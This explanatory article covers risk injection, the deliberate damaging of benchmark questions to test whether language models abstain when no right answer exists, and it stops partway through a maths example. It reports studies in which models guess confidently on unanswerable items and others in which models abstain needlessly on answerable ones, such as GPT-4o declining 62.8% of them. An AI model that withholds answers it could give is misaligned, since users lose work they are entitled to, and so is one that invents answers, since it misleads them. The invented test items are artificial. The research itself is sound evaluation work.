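# Risk injection: damaging test questions on purpose to learn when language models should abstain

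## What abstaining means and why test questions are damaged on purpose

Risk injection is a way of testing whether language models recognise questions they should leave unanswered, and of training them to do so. A tester takes a question with a known right answer, changes it so that no right answer remains, and checks whether the model still answers. Shen and Kejriwal (2023), in *A Formalism and Approach for Improving Robustness of Large Language Models*, introduced the term while working with multiple-choice tests of common-sense reasoning. They call a fixed recipe for damaging questions a risk injection function. Their simplest recipe deletes the question and keeps the answer choices, so nobody can say which of "hen", "cow" and "horse" is right.

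Risk injection is part of a wider effort to stop language models from confidently stating falsehoods. A wrong answer often does more harm than no answer, because readers are less likely to look elsewhere after getting a plausible wrong date than after being told "I don't know."

### How a model answers, and how it can decline

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each token that could come next, given the text so far, then picks one and adds it. It does this whether or not it ever learned the relevant fact, which is one source of confident errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe asking ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for and getting three different wrong answers.

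A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that should reflect how likely an answer is to be right. On a multiple-choice question, the model can give each choice a probability, and Shen and Kejriwal require these to sum to 1. Some choice therefore always ranks first or ties for first, even when every choice is absurd.

Free-text answers need a different method. One option, which Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues use in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), is to show the model its own proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and compare the scores it gives to "True" and "False" as the next word. The raw scores can be too high or too low, so the researchers fit a correction using 500 questions with known answers. The aim is calibration, which Kalai and colleagues explain with the example of weather forecasting. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance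 of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

To abstain is to decline to answer because no reliable answer is available. This differs from refusing a harmful request, which a model does because answering would be unsafe, even if it could answer well (Lim, Kim and colleagues, *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, 2026).

Usage in the field is looser. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, calls both behaviours abstention. Leaving harm aside, it gives two grounds for abstaining. The question may be ambiguous, incomplete or beyond what any person or model could know, or the question may be sound but the model may be unable to answer it. Much of the difficulty in scoring abstention arises because a rule can be good at detecting one of these problems and poor at detecting the other.

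An abstention rule decides whether a model answers or abstains. It can be a threshold, such as "answer if the confidence score is at least 0.60", a separate program that uses the question and the model's scores, or a tendency the model learned in training. Shen and Kejriwal call it the decision rule and pair it with a selection rule that picks an answer, in their case the choice with the highest confidence. Models that only score choices have no abstention rule of their own, so by default they always answer. Chatbots have a kind of abstention rule, since they sometimes reply that none of the options looks right, but in 2023 their developers had not disclosed how it worked. Shen and Kejriwal therefore added an external rule to the model.

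### Benchmarks in which every question has an answer

Most benchmarks supply a right answer for every question. Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *Defining and Evaluating Decision and Composite Risk in Language Models*, point out that on such a benchmark, a rule that always answers makes no mistake about whether a question has an answer. A more careful rule can at best tie with it, so the benchmark cannot distinguish a rule that detects bad questions from no rule at all.

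The usual scoring encourages guessing. Accuracy gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical models with the same knowledge. Model A abstains when it is unsure, Model B always guesses, and Model B gets the higher score. Kalai and colleagues report a similar result for real models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

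Training can create the same incentive. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, note that when only success earns reward, an attempt with a small chance of success always has a higher expected reward than a safe fallback.

One remedy is to penalize wrong answers. Terven and colleagues choose a threshold τ and score a right answer 1 − τ, a wrong answer −τ and an abstention 0. An answer with probability p of being right scores p − τ on average, so answering scores better than abstaining only when p exceeds τ. With τ at 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85.

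This fixes the incentive, but it does not add unanswerable questions to the test. A model could score well on ordinary trivia under this scheme and still invent an answer to a question with a false premise. Users do ask such questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of the leading models at the time on 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and additional training in reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science.

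Testers can get unanswerable questions by collecting them, as Kirichenko and colleagues did, or by having people write them, as for the reading test SQuAD 2.0. They can also damage existing questions, which takes little work. Testers then know that the model should abstain, because they removed the answer themselves. They can also compare how the model handles the damaged and original versions of each question, which helps show whether it responded to the missing answer or just found the topic hard.

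In an early test, Shen and Kejriwal gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo equal numbers of original and damaged questions. It answered 88.7% of the damaged ones, and its choices between answering and abstaining were correct 55.7% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. These figures imply that it answered almost every original question, so an ordinary benchmark containing only the originals would have shown no fault in its choices about when to answer.

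### Decision risk and composite risk

There are two ways to say that an abstention rule got a question wrong, and they correspond to the two grounds for abstaining.

Decision risk depends on whether the question has a right answer, not on which answer the model would have given. Shen and Kejriwal define it as 1 if the rule answers a question that has no right answer or abstains on a question that has one, and 0 otherwise.

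Composite risk is defined only for questions with exactly one right answer. It equals 1 if the rule lets the model give a wrong answer, or if the rule makes the model abstain when its answer would have been right. Otherwise it equals 0.

Let d be 1 if the rule answers and 0 if it abstains. Let a be 1 if the question has a right answer and 0 otherwise, and let m be 1 if the model's top choice is that answer and 0 otherwise. Decision risk is then 1 exactly when d ≠ a, and composite risk is 1 exactly when d ≠ m. Averaging either risk over a test set gives an error rate. Both risks count answering when the rule should abstain and abstaining when it should answer as equally bad. Shen and Kejriwal accept that one of these mistakes will matter more than the other in some applications, and medicine is a likely example.

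The eight questions below and their confidence scores are invented. The rule is to answer when the top score is at least 0.60. Questions 5 to 8 are damaged versions of questions 1 to 4.

| No. | Question and choices | Right answer | Top choice and score | Rule | Decision risk | Composite risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which animal lays eggs? Hen, cow, horse | Hen | Hen, 0.96 | Answer | 0 | 0 |
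| 2 | Which city is the capital of Australia? Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne | Canberra | Sydney, 0.72 | Answer | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Which metal is liquid at room temperature? Mercury, tin, zinc | Mercury | Mercury, 0.52 | Abstain | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | In which year did the Eiffel Tower open? 1887, 1889, 1891 | 1889 | 1887, 0.41 | Abstain | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | Which animal lays eggs? Dog, cow, horse | None | Dog, 0.66 | Answer | 1 | Undefined |
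| 6 | Which city is the capital of Australia? Mercury, tin, zinc | None | Mercury, 0.37 | Abstain | 0 | Undefined |
| 7 | Which metal is liquid at room temperature? 1887, 1889, 1891 | None | 1889, 0.35 | Abstain | 0 | Undefined |
| 8 | In which year did the Eiffel Tower open? 1887, 1891, 1902 | None | 1887, 0.55 | Abstain | 0 | Undefined |

The threshold rule makes three decision errors in eight (questions 3, 4 and 5) and two composite errors in four (questions 2 and 3). A rule that always answered would make four decision errors, one on each damaged question, so the threshold rule does slightly better. On the four undamaged questions alone, the threshold rule does worse, making two decision errors while always answering makes none.

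The two definitions disagree on the Eiffel Tower question. It has a right answer, so abstaining is an error by decision risk, but the model would have said 1887, so abstaining was correct by composite risk. They also disagree on the Australian question, where answering is fine by decision risk but an error by composite risk. No rule can satisfy both definitions on a question that has an answer the model will miss, because abstaining is an error by decision risk and answering is an error by composite risk. On original questions, the two therefore disagree exactly as often as the model's top choice is wrong, which is 5% of the time for a model that gets 95% right and half the time in the table.

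The gap can be very large on hard questions. Arora and colleagues trained models to say "I don't know" on mathematics problems they were unlikely to solve, and tested them on AIME, an American school competition in which every problem has an answer. Their most cautious version gave wrong answers 8.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% for a model trained only to succeed. Its rate of right answers was 3.1 percentage points lower, so its abstention rate was about 73 points higher. Decision risk would count all of those additional abstentions as errors, while composite risk would count most of them as correct, which is surely the better way to count them for a user who needs to rely on the answers.

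Composite risk has two disadvantages. It does not apply to the damaged egg question, where the model picked a dog with a score of 0.66. It also requires the tester to know what the model would have answered when it abstained. This is easy to find out if a separate rule decides when to abstain, because the model still picks an answer, but harder if the model itself writes "I don't know" without choosing one.

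Damaging questions supplies labels for decision risk only. The tester knows that question 5 has no answer because it was damaged, but can't tell from the damage whether the model will get question 2 wrong. Shen and Kejriwal therefore measure decision risk on a set with half its questions damaged, and composite risk on the original questions alone. They split composite risk into sensitivity (how often the rule lets right answers through) and specificity (how often it holds wrong ones back).

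### Taking the answer away, or only making it harder to find

A question can be changed in two ways, and what the model should do afterwards depends on which was used. An answer-removing perturbation leaves the question with no supportable answer, while an answer-preserving one does not change the right answer but may make the model more likely to miss it.

Suppose a tester shows a model a library's opening hours and asks, "What time does the library close on Sunday?" The notice gives closing times of 6 pm on weekdays, 5 pm on Saturday and 4 pm on Sunday. If the tester deletes the Sunday line, the notice no longer contains the answer and the model should abstain. If the tester instead keeps the line and adds the hours of nine other branches, the answer is still 4 pm, but the model now sees ten Sunday closing times and may well pick the wrong one.

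The tester can also remove the answer by changing the question and leaving the notice alone. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to do this by dropping the phrase that limits the question to a single answer, such as a year, a place or an edition number. Without the day, "What time does the library close?" has three possible answers. A helpful assistant might ask which day, or list all three times, but it has no basis for giving just one.

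Shen and Kejriwal used an answer-preserving change in a case study of choice overload, the difficulty people have deciding among too many options. They kept the right answer and listed it with enough wrong ones to make 5, 10 or 15 choices. Accuracy generally fell as the list grew, although 5 choices with randomly drawn wrong answers often made the questions easier.

Abstaining is correct whatever the model knows only after answer-removing damage. An answer-preserving change leaves the question answerable, so by decision risk the model should always respond, however confusing the question has become. Composite risk is the right measure for these questions, and by that measure the correct choice varies from model to model. A strong model that still finds the Sunday time should give it, and a weak one that would misread the notice should abstain. A tester who labels both kinds of damaged question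 "abstain" will teach some models to withhold correct answers.

### Coverage and its price

A model can avoid wrong answers by never answering, so a report of its error rate should also give its coverage, the share of questions it answers. The error rate among those answers is often called selective risk. If a model answers 60 questions out of 100 and gets 12 wrong, its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 20%. A model that always abstains has zero coverage, and its selective risk is undefined.

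Raising the threshold lowers coverage because the model withholds its lowest-scoring answers. This should also lower the error rate if wrong answers tend to score lower than right ones. In the table's four original questions, a threshold of zero gives full coverage with half the answers wrong. At 0.50, the model answers three questions and gets one wrong. At 0.60, it also withholds its correct answer about mercury but still gives its confident wrong answer about Sydney, so coverage falls to 50% and the error rate rises back to 50%. Removing the Sydney mistake takes a threshold above 0.72, which leaves only one answer.

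Better confidence scores can raise coverage while lowering the error rate. Terven and colleagues compared the corrected confidence scores of Qwen3-14B, an open model, with those of a separately trained scorer. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the trained scorer raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among the answers from 23.0% to 14.5%, with results pooled across thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The gain was weaker on a second question set, NQ-Open, where the scorer still beat the model's own confidence but did worse than a system that never answered, under the penalty for errors.

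When a test includes damaged questions, full coverage is no longer ideal. If half the questions are damaged, a rule that makes no decision errors has a coverage of exactly 50%. A rule that tosses a coin could have the same coverage, so the tester has to check which questions the model answered as well as how many.

The tester first chooses how to damage the questions, then checks that the damage took effect. If the library closed at the same hour every day, for example, dropping "on Sunday" from a question about its closing time would remove nothing needed to answer it. The tester then trains an abstention rule on original and damaged questions together and tests it on questions not used in training, some with the same kind of damage and some with a different kind. The last step is to find out whether a rule that passes this test also abstains in the right places on questions nobody has altered.

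## Taking the right answer out of multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest kind to damage. A benchmark file lists the question, the right answer and the wrong answers separately, so a short script can delete or swap any of them. Shen and Kejriwal wrote three risk injection functions that do this and applied them to four benchmarks of everyday reasoning. Of these, PIQA, which asks about practical tasks such as keeping earphone cords from tangling, offers two choices per question, and HellaSwag offers four.

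### Three risk injection functions

No-Question blanks the question and leaves the choices unchanged. Wrong-Question also keeps the choices, but replaces the question with one from an unrelated item in the same benchmark. No-Right-Answer keeps the question and the wrong choices, but replaces the right choice with one from an unrelated item. Shen and Kejriwal shorten No-Question to "NQ", which in most other work means Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, so the full name is clearer.

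The table shows how each function changes an invented question. The question in the unrelated item is why Maria set her alarm for 4 am, and its right answer is "To catch an early flight".

| Version | Question | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Original | What should you use to soak up water spilled on a table? | A cotton towel, a sheet of foil, a plastic bag, a metal spoon |
| No-Question | (blank) | A cotton towel, a sheet of foil, a plastic bag, a metal spoon |
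| Wrong-Question | Why did Maria set her alarm for 4 am? | A cotton towel, a sheet of foil, a plastic bag, a metal spoon |
| No-Right-Answer | What should you use to soak up water spilled on a table? | To catch an early flight, a sheet of foil, a plastic bag, a metal spoon |

To abstain on a blank question, a model only has to detect that the question is missing, and a rule that checked for zero length would catch every case. That is probably why a classifier that Shen and Kejriwal trained on blank questions recognised new ones almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the other two kinds of damage, Wrong-Question and No-Right-Answer. Their 2024 paper uses only those two.

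The Wrong-Question version requires the model to compare the question with the choices. The comparison is still easy in this example, because a "why" question needs a reason and all four choices are household objects. A model could abstain correctly by detecting this mismatch, even if it couldn't explain why anyone gets up at 4 am.

No-Right-Answer is the only one of the three functions that usually requires knowledge of the subject, in this case that foil, plastic and metal don't absorb water. A model that lacks reliable knowledge about foil can't distinguish a question with no right answer from one where foil is the right answer. But the damage is detectable here too, because the choice about the flight is off topic. A model that learned to abstain whenever one choice was off topic would pass the test without considering the other three.

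Off-topic choices are also easy to dismiss. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, took questions about long articles and replaced all the wrong choices with right answers to questions about other articles. The average accuracy of five open models rose from 75.8% to 84.2%, even though the models had 20 choices instead of four. Models therefore probably rarely pick the borrowed choice in No-Right-Answer, and a damaged four-choice question works much like a question with three choices, all wrong. On PIQA, the function leaves one relevant choice beside an irrelevant one, so a model that works by elimination will pick the relevant one.

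In their study of choice overload, Shen and Kejriwal ranked other questions by their similarity to the target and borrowed a wrong answer from each of the closest. With five choices, this lowered accuracy on nearly every benchmark. They defined No-Right-Answer with a choice from an unrelated question, but it could use the same ranking to borrow more tempting ones.

### GPT-3.5 without training

When GPT-3.5-Turbo decided for itself whether to answer, it answered 88.7% of the damaged questions, and its decisions were right 55.7% of the time. It did slightly better than chance only because it declined about one damaged question in nine. Shen and Kejriwal report a single figure for all the damaged questions, so the result does not show whether the model spotted mismatched questions more easily than missing answers.

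### Replacing the right answer with "none of the above"

Another way to remove the right answer is to replace it with "none of the above". The question then technically has a right choice, so it would count as answerable under decision risk. But to choose "none of the above" for the right reason, a model has to reject every other choice, as No-Right-Answer also requires.

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, made this substitution in 13,346 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. They wanted to separate reasoning from memory, since a model that has memorised the original answer will not find it in the list. On average, models lost 57% of their original accuracy. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 66% to 9%, far below the 25% expected from random guessing. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, and DeepSeek-R1-70B, which had the smallest loss,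 fell from 72% to 60%. The average loss was still 50% on university entrance questions that had never been public, which suggests that memory explains only part of the drop.

A score below chance means that a model is avoiding the "none" option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learned this from exams, where "none of the above" is common but seldom right. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that a model compares the choices and picks the least bad one without checking whether it is good enough. In that study, only two versions of GPT-4o scored above 48.5% after the substitution, even when the instructions included worked examples with "none of the above" as the right answer. GPT-4o still failed on more than 31% of the questions.

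Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to a sample of 100 medical exam questions. A clinician confirmed that "None of the other answers" was right for 68 of them after the swap. On those 68, DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 right answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. The other three models each got between 18 and 25 fewer right. The estimates are rough because there were so few questions, and the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from about 3 to 19 percentage points.

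Bedi and colleagues take the drops as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning. That may be too strong, because a model could reason well about a patient and still choose the nearest acceptable treatment when the best one is missing. The two models trained for reasoning did best, which seems to conflict with the AbstentionBench finding that such training makes abstention worse. The results may differ because "none" is a listed option here, so choosing it counts as a correct answer, which reasoning training rewards.

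"None" is right on every altered question, so a model that always chose it would get a perfect score. A fair test of abstention also needs questions where "none" is available but wrong. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) and an earlier benchmark, Abstain-QA, tested "none" as both a right and a wrong answer.

### Abstain-QA

Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, built Abstain-QA from 2,900 questions with five choices each, one of which is always "I Don't Know/None of the above". In half the questions, they replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, so "I Don't Know/None of the above" became the correct choice. The questions come from MMLU, from PopQA (simple facts about people and works), and from a new set about Carnatic music, the classical music of southern India.

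GPT-4 Turbo chose the escape option on 83.6% of the damaged PopQA questions, but on only 32.8% of the damaged music questions and 26.0% of the damaged MMLU questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo chose it on 2.4% of the damaged MMLU questions, which is worse than its result in Shen and Kejriwal's test. GPT-4 Turbo may score high on PopQA because it first recalls the fact and then looks for it in the list. Many MMLU questions require working something out, and a model that starts from the choices may pick one of them. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to reason step by step before choosing raised its MMLU figure to 39.4%, which fits this explanation.

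The researchers also tried adding a warning that wrong answers could do great harm and that the model should take the escape option at the slightest doubt. With this warning, GPT-4 Turbo declined 38.6% of the damaged MMLU questions, and its accuracy on the intact ones fell only from 77.0% to 75.0%. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, went from declining 18.6% of the damaged questions to declining 71.4%, but it had mostly become more cautious about all questions, and its accuracy on the intact ones fell from 46.6% to 26.6%. A harsher warning, in which the user would go to prison for the model's mistakes, helped GPT-4 Turbo a little more than the first warning did and helped Mistral 7B much less.

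Abstain-QA's escape option combines "I don't know" with "the answer isn't here", so when a model picks it, a tester can't tell which of the two applies. Another weakness is that some of the questions are visibly damaged. Two of the music examples that Madhusudhan and colleagues print list the same wrong answer twice.

### Leaving only wrong choices

A tester can also delete the right answer without offering an escape option. *Wait, that's not an option* (2024) gave models two choices, both wrong, and counted a response as a success if the model pointed out the problem or supplied the right answer. Larger models generally did better. The study varied the instructions, and the hardest version required the model to pick one of the two choices. A model that did so was following instructions, so a low score on that version at least partly measures obedience.

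Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, deleted the right answer from 1,118 ten-choice mathematics questions and told models to reply "ABSTAIN" if none of the remaining choices was correct. A right answer would earn 4 points, a wrong one would lose 1, and abstaining would score 0. They also ran each original question three times and looked separately at the questions a model got right every time. If a model picks a wrong choice on the altered version of one of those questions, it is probably not because it couldn't solve the problem.

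GPT-5 scored 98.3% on the original questions. When the right answer was removed from questions it had reliably solved, it picked a wrong choice 10.2% of the time. The rate was 9.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 19.4% for Claude Sonnet 5, although Claude was slightly more accurate than Gemini on the originals. GPT-5 and Gemini ran at low reasoning settings and Claude at a medium one, so more reasoning might lower these rates.

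A missing answer may be easier to detect in mathematics, because a model can calculate the answer and compare it with the choices. On 340 questions from mixed subjects, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong choice 46.5% of the time, compared with 14.4% in mathematics. Kim and Jung caution against a direct comparison, since the two sets also differ in size and number of choices.

Their design does not measure excessive caution. The models could abstain only on the damaged questions, so a model that always abstained would have looked perfect.

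### Telling the model that it may decline

How often a model abstains depends heavily on its instructions. Kim and Jung compared three instructions, all of which included the scoring rule. When Gemini 3 Flash was told only that it could abstain and should maximise its expected score, its rate of wrong picks on reliably solved questions was 31.2%. Telling it to abstain when unsure made no real difference (32.5%), but telling it to abstain if none of the choices was correct lowered the rate to 9.1%. This last instruction worked best for all six models compared.

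Changing the penalty for a wrong answer had little effect. Under the standard scoring, answering beats abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above one fifth, so a model should answer even when it thinks it is probably wrong. Doubling the penalty to 2 points raises the break-even point only to one third. A model that doesn't suspect the right answer is missing will usually be more confident than that, so it has little reason to abstain at either penalty.

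Eltahir and colleagues removed the right answers from multiple-choice questions about long articles and tested the same removals in three formats. One format listed "none of these" as a choice on every question, and another offered "none" only in the instructions. Both kept the number of choices constant so that a shorter list would not reveal that an answer had been removed.

The third format was their own method, answer pooling. They put all 20 choices from five questions about one article into a single list and asked the model to match each question with its answer. Then they deleted two of the right answers and let the model write "none". The right answers to the other three questions stay in the list, and they are on topic and true of the article, so this format avoids the stray choice that reveals a damaged question in No-Right-Answer.

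The table gives the share of questions with a missing answer that four of the eleven models answered anyway.

| Model | "None" printed as a choice | "None" allowed in the instructions | Pooled choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.3% | 12.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 12.0% | 17.3% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 33.7% | 49.7% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7% | 97.5% | 99.8% |

All eleven models followed the same order. Qwen3-8B looks moderately good at noticing missing answers in one format and almost incapable of it in another, even though the questions and deleted answers are the same. The models answered with little or no reasoning, which probably widened the gaps. The result also counts against the idea that models simply avoid the words "none of the above", since these models declined more often when those words were on the list.

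Compared with pooling, the printed option made ten of the eleven models decline more questions that did have an answer. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the share of these questions declined rose from 14.4% to 27.0%.

### Cost and difficulty

| Method | Work for the tester | What makes it harder | How the model knows it may decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-Question | A script | Very little | Up to the tester |
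| Wrong-Question | A script | A borrowed question on a similar subject | Up to the tester |
| No-Right-Answer | A script and a check | Better wrong choices, including the borrowed one | Up to the tester |
| "None of the above" in place of the answer | A script and a check | Better wrong choices | A printed choice |
| Abstain-QA | A new wrong choice and a check | Better wrong choices, less familiar subjects | A printed choice, sometimes with a warning |
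| Deletion alone, as in Kim and Jung | A script and a check | Better wrong choices | An instruction |
| Answer pooling | A script and a check | More questions in each group | An instruction |

Removing the right answer takes almost no work. Most of the work is in checking that no other choice is right. Bedi and colleagues dropped 32 of their 100 questions after the clinician's review, and Kim and Jung dropped 119 of 1,237. No-Question avoids this problem, but models can often guess the intended answer from the choices alone.

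Testers can easily produce thousands of blank and mismatched questions, but a capable model should find them easy, and a good score on them is weak evidence of how it will handle harder cases. Deleting the right answer makes a more demanding test. Its difficulty depends mostly on the benchmark's existing wrong choices, so to make it harder, a tester has to write better ones or borrow them from related questions. Pooling automates the borrowing, but it only works on benchmarks with several questions about the same passage or topic.

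## Removing or corrupting information in passages, maths problems and images

Most questions people ask a language model come without a list of choices, so there is no right choice to delete. The tester has to damage whatever the answer depends on, such as a sentence in a passage, a number in a maths problem or the picture a question refers to. This takes more care than editing a list, because the model may still reach the answer by using a fact it learned in training, remembering the undamaged problem or guessing well from the wording.

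### SQuAD 2.0 and its human-written questions

Before language models could write convincing unanswerable questions, people wrote them by hand. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, a reading test. Its predecessor, SQuAD 1.1, pairs each paragraph with questions whose answers are always phrases in that paragraph. A system can do well on such a test by picking the phrase that looks most related to the question, without checking that the paragraph supports it. Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 unanswerable questions about the same paragraphs.

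Each new question had to be on topic, and the paragraph had to contain a tempting wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty that banned the hunting of some whales but doesn't name it, and also names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A system that looks for the name of a law will find that one when asked "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" When systems or people wrongly answered an unanswerable question, their answer exactly matched the tempting wrong answer about half the time.

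The workers saw existing questions for inspiration, and many of the questions they wrote read like edited versions of answerable ones. Of 100 sampled questions, 21 swapped in a different name, number or date, 20 used an antonym, and 9 added or removed a negation. Seven were in fact answerable.

The usual score for SQuAD is F1, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the right one. If the right answer is "Migratory Bird Conservation Act" and a system answers "Conservation Act", its precision is 100% because every word it gave is right, and its recall is 50% because it gave only two of the four words. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or about 67%. On a question with no answer, abstaining scores 100% and any answer scores 0.

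The best of the three systems tested scored 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1 but 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, even after training on unanswerable questions of the same kind. The human score fell only from 91.2 to 89.5. Because 48.9% of the SQuAD 2.0 test questions have no answer, a system that always abstained would have scored 48.9. The best system's score was closer to that than to the human score.

Rajpurkar and colleagues also compared their questions with ones damaged by programs. One program paired each question with a different paragraph from the same article, much as Wrong-Question pairs choices with a borrowed question. Another replaced names, numbers and adjectives in the question by fixed rules. The best system scored 83.0 on the first set and 89.6 on the second, against 67.6 on the matching SQuAD 2.0 questions. It had trained on each kind of damage before the test, so it probably learned the surface signs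 the programs left. In 2018, programs could produce such questions with little effort, but the questions were easy to spot, so testers who wanted harder ones needed people to write them.

### RefusalBench and six kinds of defect

Language models now offer a third option because they can make subtle edits in large numbers. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) used them to damage questions for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds relevant passages and a language model answers from them. The paper distinguishes six defects.

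| Defect | What the passage contains | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A grey harbour seal and a red wax seal | What colour is the seal? |
| Contradiction | An archive dates a treaty to 1918, a history book to 1919 | In what year did the parties sign the treaty? |
| Missing information | A company bought another for an undisclosed sum | How much did it cost? |
| False premise | A carmaker never released its planned Model Z | How many Model Z cars did it sell? |
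| Wrong level of detail | Sales figures for 2021 and 2022 | How did the company grow over the past decade? |
| Opinion or prediction | Last quarter's sales | What will next quarter's sales be? |

For these defects, Muhamed and colleagues wrote 176 recipes, about ten for each defect at each of three intensities. The model should still answer at low intensity but abstain at medium and high intensity. For missing information, a low-intensity recipe deletes the month from a date when the question asks only for the year. A medium-intensity recipe replaces a price with "an undisclosed amount". A high-intensity recipe replaces the whole passage with text on another subject, so that a question about Brazil's exports comes with a passage about Italian Renaissance art.

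Higher-intensity defects are more obvious, which should make abstaining easier, and the models did abstain more often as intensity rose. The low-intensity questions are altered in ways that preserve the answer, to identify models that abstain whenever they notice a minor defect.

The researchers began with 100 short factual questions, each with one Wikipedia passage. All the leading models in the study could answer these before they were damaged. The researchers added 100 questions that needed longer answers, each with ten passages, at most five of them relevant. Four models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon's Nova Pro) applied the recipes and then judged every result. A damaged question entered the benchmark only if all four approved it. Unanimity was necessary because GPT-4o and Nova Pro approved every one of their own single-passage questions. This process produced 1,600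 single-passage questions and 1,506 with several passages. A human expert reviewed 180 of each and passed 93.1% of the single-passage sample and 88.3% of the multi-passage sample. The ambiguity category had the lowest pass rate in both.

### What RefusalBench found

With one passage, Claude Sonnet 4 did best, abstaining for the right reason on 73.0% of the questions it should not have answered. With several passages, its score fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 led with 47.4%. Several passages give a model more material to build an answer from. Amazon's Nova Premier answered 53.7% of the multi-passage questions on which it should have abstained.

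On Muhamed and colleagues' measure of "refusal accuracy", a model scored only if it abstained with the code for the right defect, so the measure understates how often models abstained. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the single-passage questions on which it should have abstained, but when it rightly abstained, it named the right defect only 54.1% of the time.

The most common mistake was to report missing information when the defect was something else. When given one passage, models correctly identified missing information between 76% and 98% of the time, while the best score for identifying a wrong level of detail was 31.1%. Muhamed and colleagues interpret this as a shallow understanding of uncertainty. But the categories overlap. If a question asks about a decade of growth and the passage covers two years, "information is missing" is a fair description. The instructions ranked the codes by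 priority to settle such cases, so some of these errors come from applying the ranking wrongly. These errors matter if an assistant has to tell the user what to fix, but much less if the tester only wants to know whether it abstains.

With one passage, models that needlessly abstained more often tended to miss fewer necessary abstentions, with a correlation of −0.78 between the two rates. GPT-4o abstained on 62.8% of the answerable questions. OpenAI's o4-mini abstained on 17.8% of them, but it answered 21.5% of the unanswerable ones. This pattern would appear if the models were about equally good at spotting defects and differed mainly in how cautious they were.

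Some of the low-intensity recipes insert a real fault, so GPT-4o's 62.8% may not be as overcautious as it looks, even though the model had answered the original versions of all these questions correctly. In one, the question asks for the chief executive of "InnoTech, the Google subsidiary", when the passage names the chief executive and doesn't mention Google. The benchmark's correct answer is the name. But under the instructions, models also had to use the false-premise code for assumptions that the passage doesn't support, so a model that followed them closely could lose marks. A good human assistant would give the name and point out the doubtful claim.

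A deeper problem with passages is that a model may be able to answer without them. Deleting "Canberra" from a passage about Australia does not stop a model from naming the capital. Muhamed and colleagues dealt with this by forbidding outside knowledge in the instructions, so a correct answer from memory counts as an error. This is reasonable for a legal or medical assistant that must cite its documents, but users of a general chatbot may want a correct answer even if it comes from memory.

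The researchers ran these tests in June and July 2025, and developers have since replaced the models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The recipes should stay useful for longer, because testers can apply them to new passages when too many of the old ones have appeared in training data. Muhamed and colleagues warn that a developer could train a model on the recipes, and the model might then learn to recognise the style of the edits.

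### Damaging a maths problem

A maths problem usually contains everything a solver needs, so memory is less of an issue and the tester can often check the damage by calculation. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used OpenAI's o3-mini to damage competition problems in five ways. They called the resulting dataset Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM) and used it for both training and testing.

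| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Delete key information | Leave out the number that a list starts with |
| Make key information vague | Replace the set of whole numbers from 1 to 2015 with "some positive integers" |
| Set impossible conditions | List a polynomial's values at 1, 4 and so on up to 3n − 1, which steps of three from 1 never reach |
| Refer to something absent | Say that a clock's hands form an angle, then ask for "the previous angle" |
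| Delete the question | Describe five consecutive whole numbers and ask nothing about them |

Song and colleagues illustrate the deletion of key information with a problem in which someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and then erases one of them. The average of the remaining numbers is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number.

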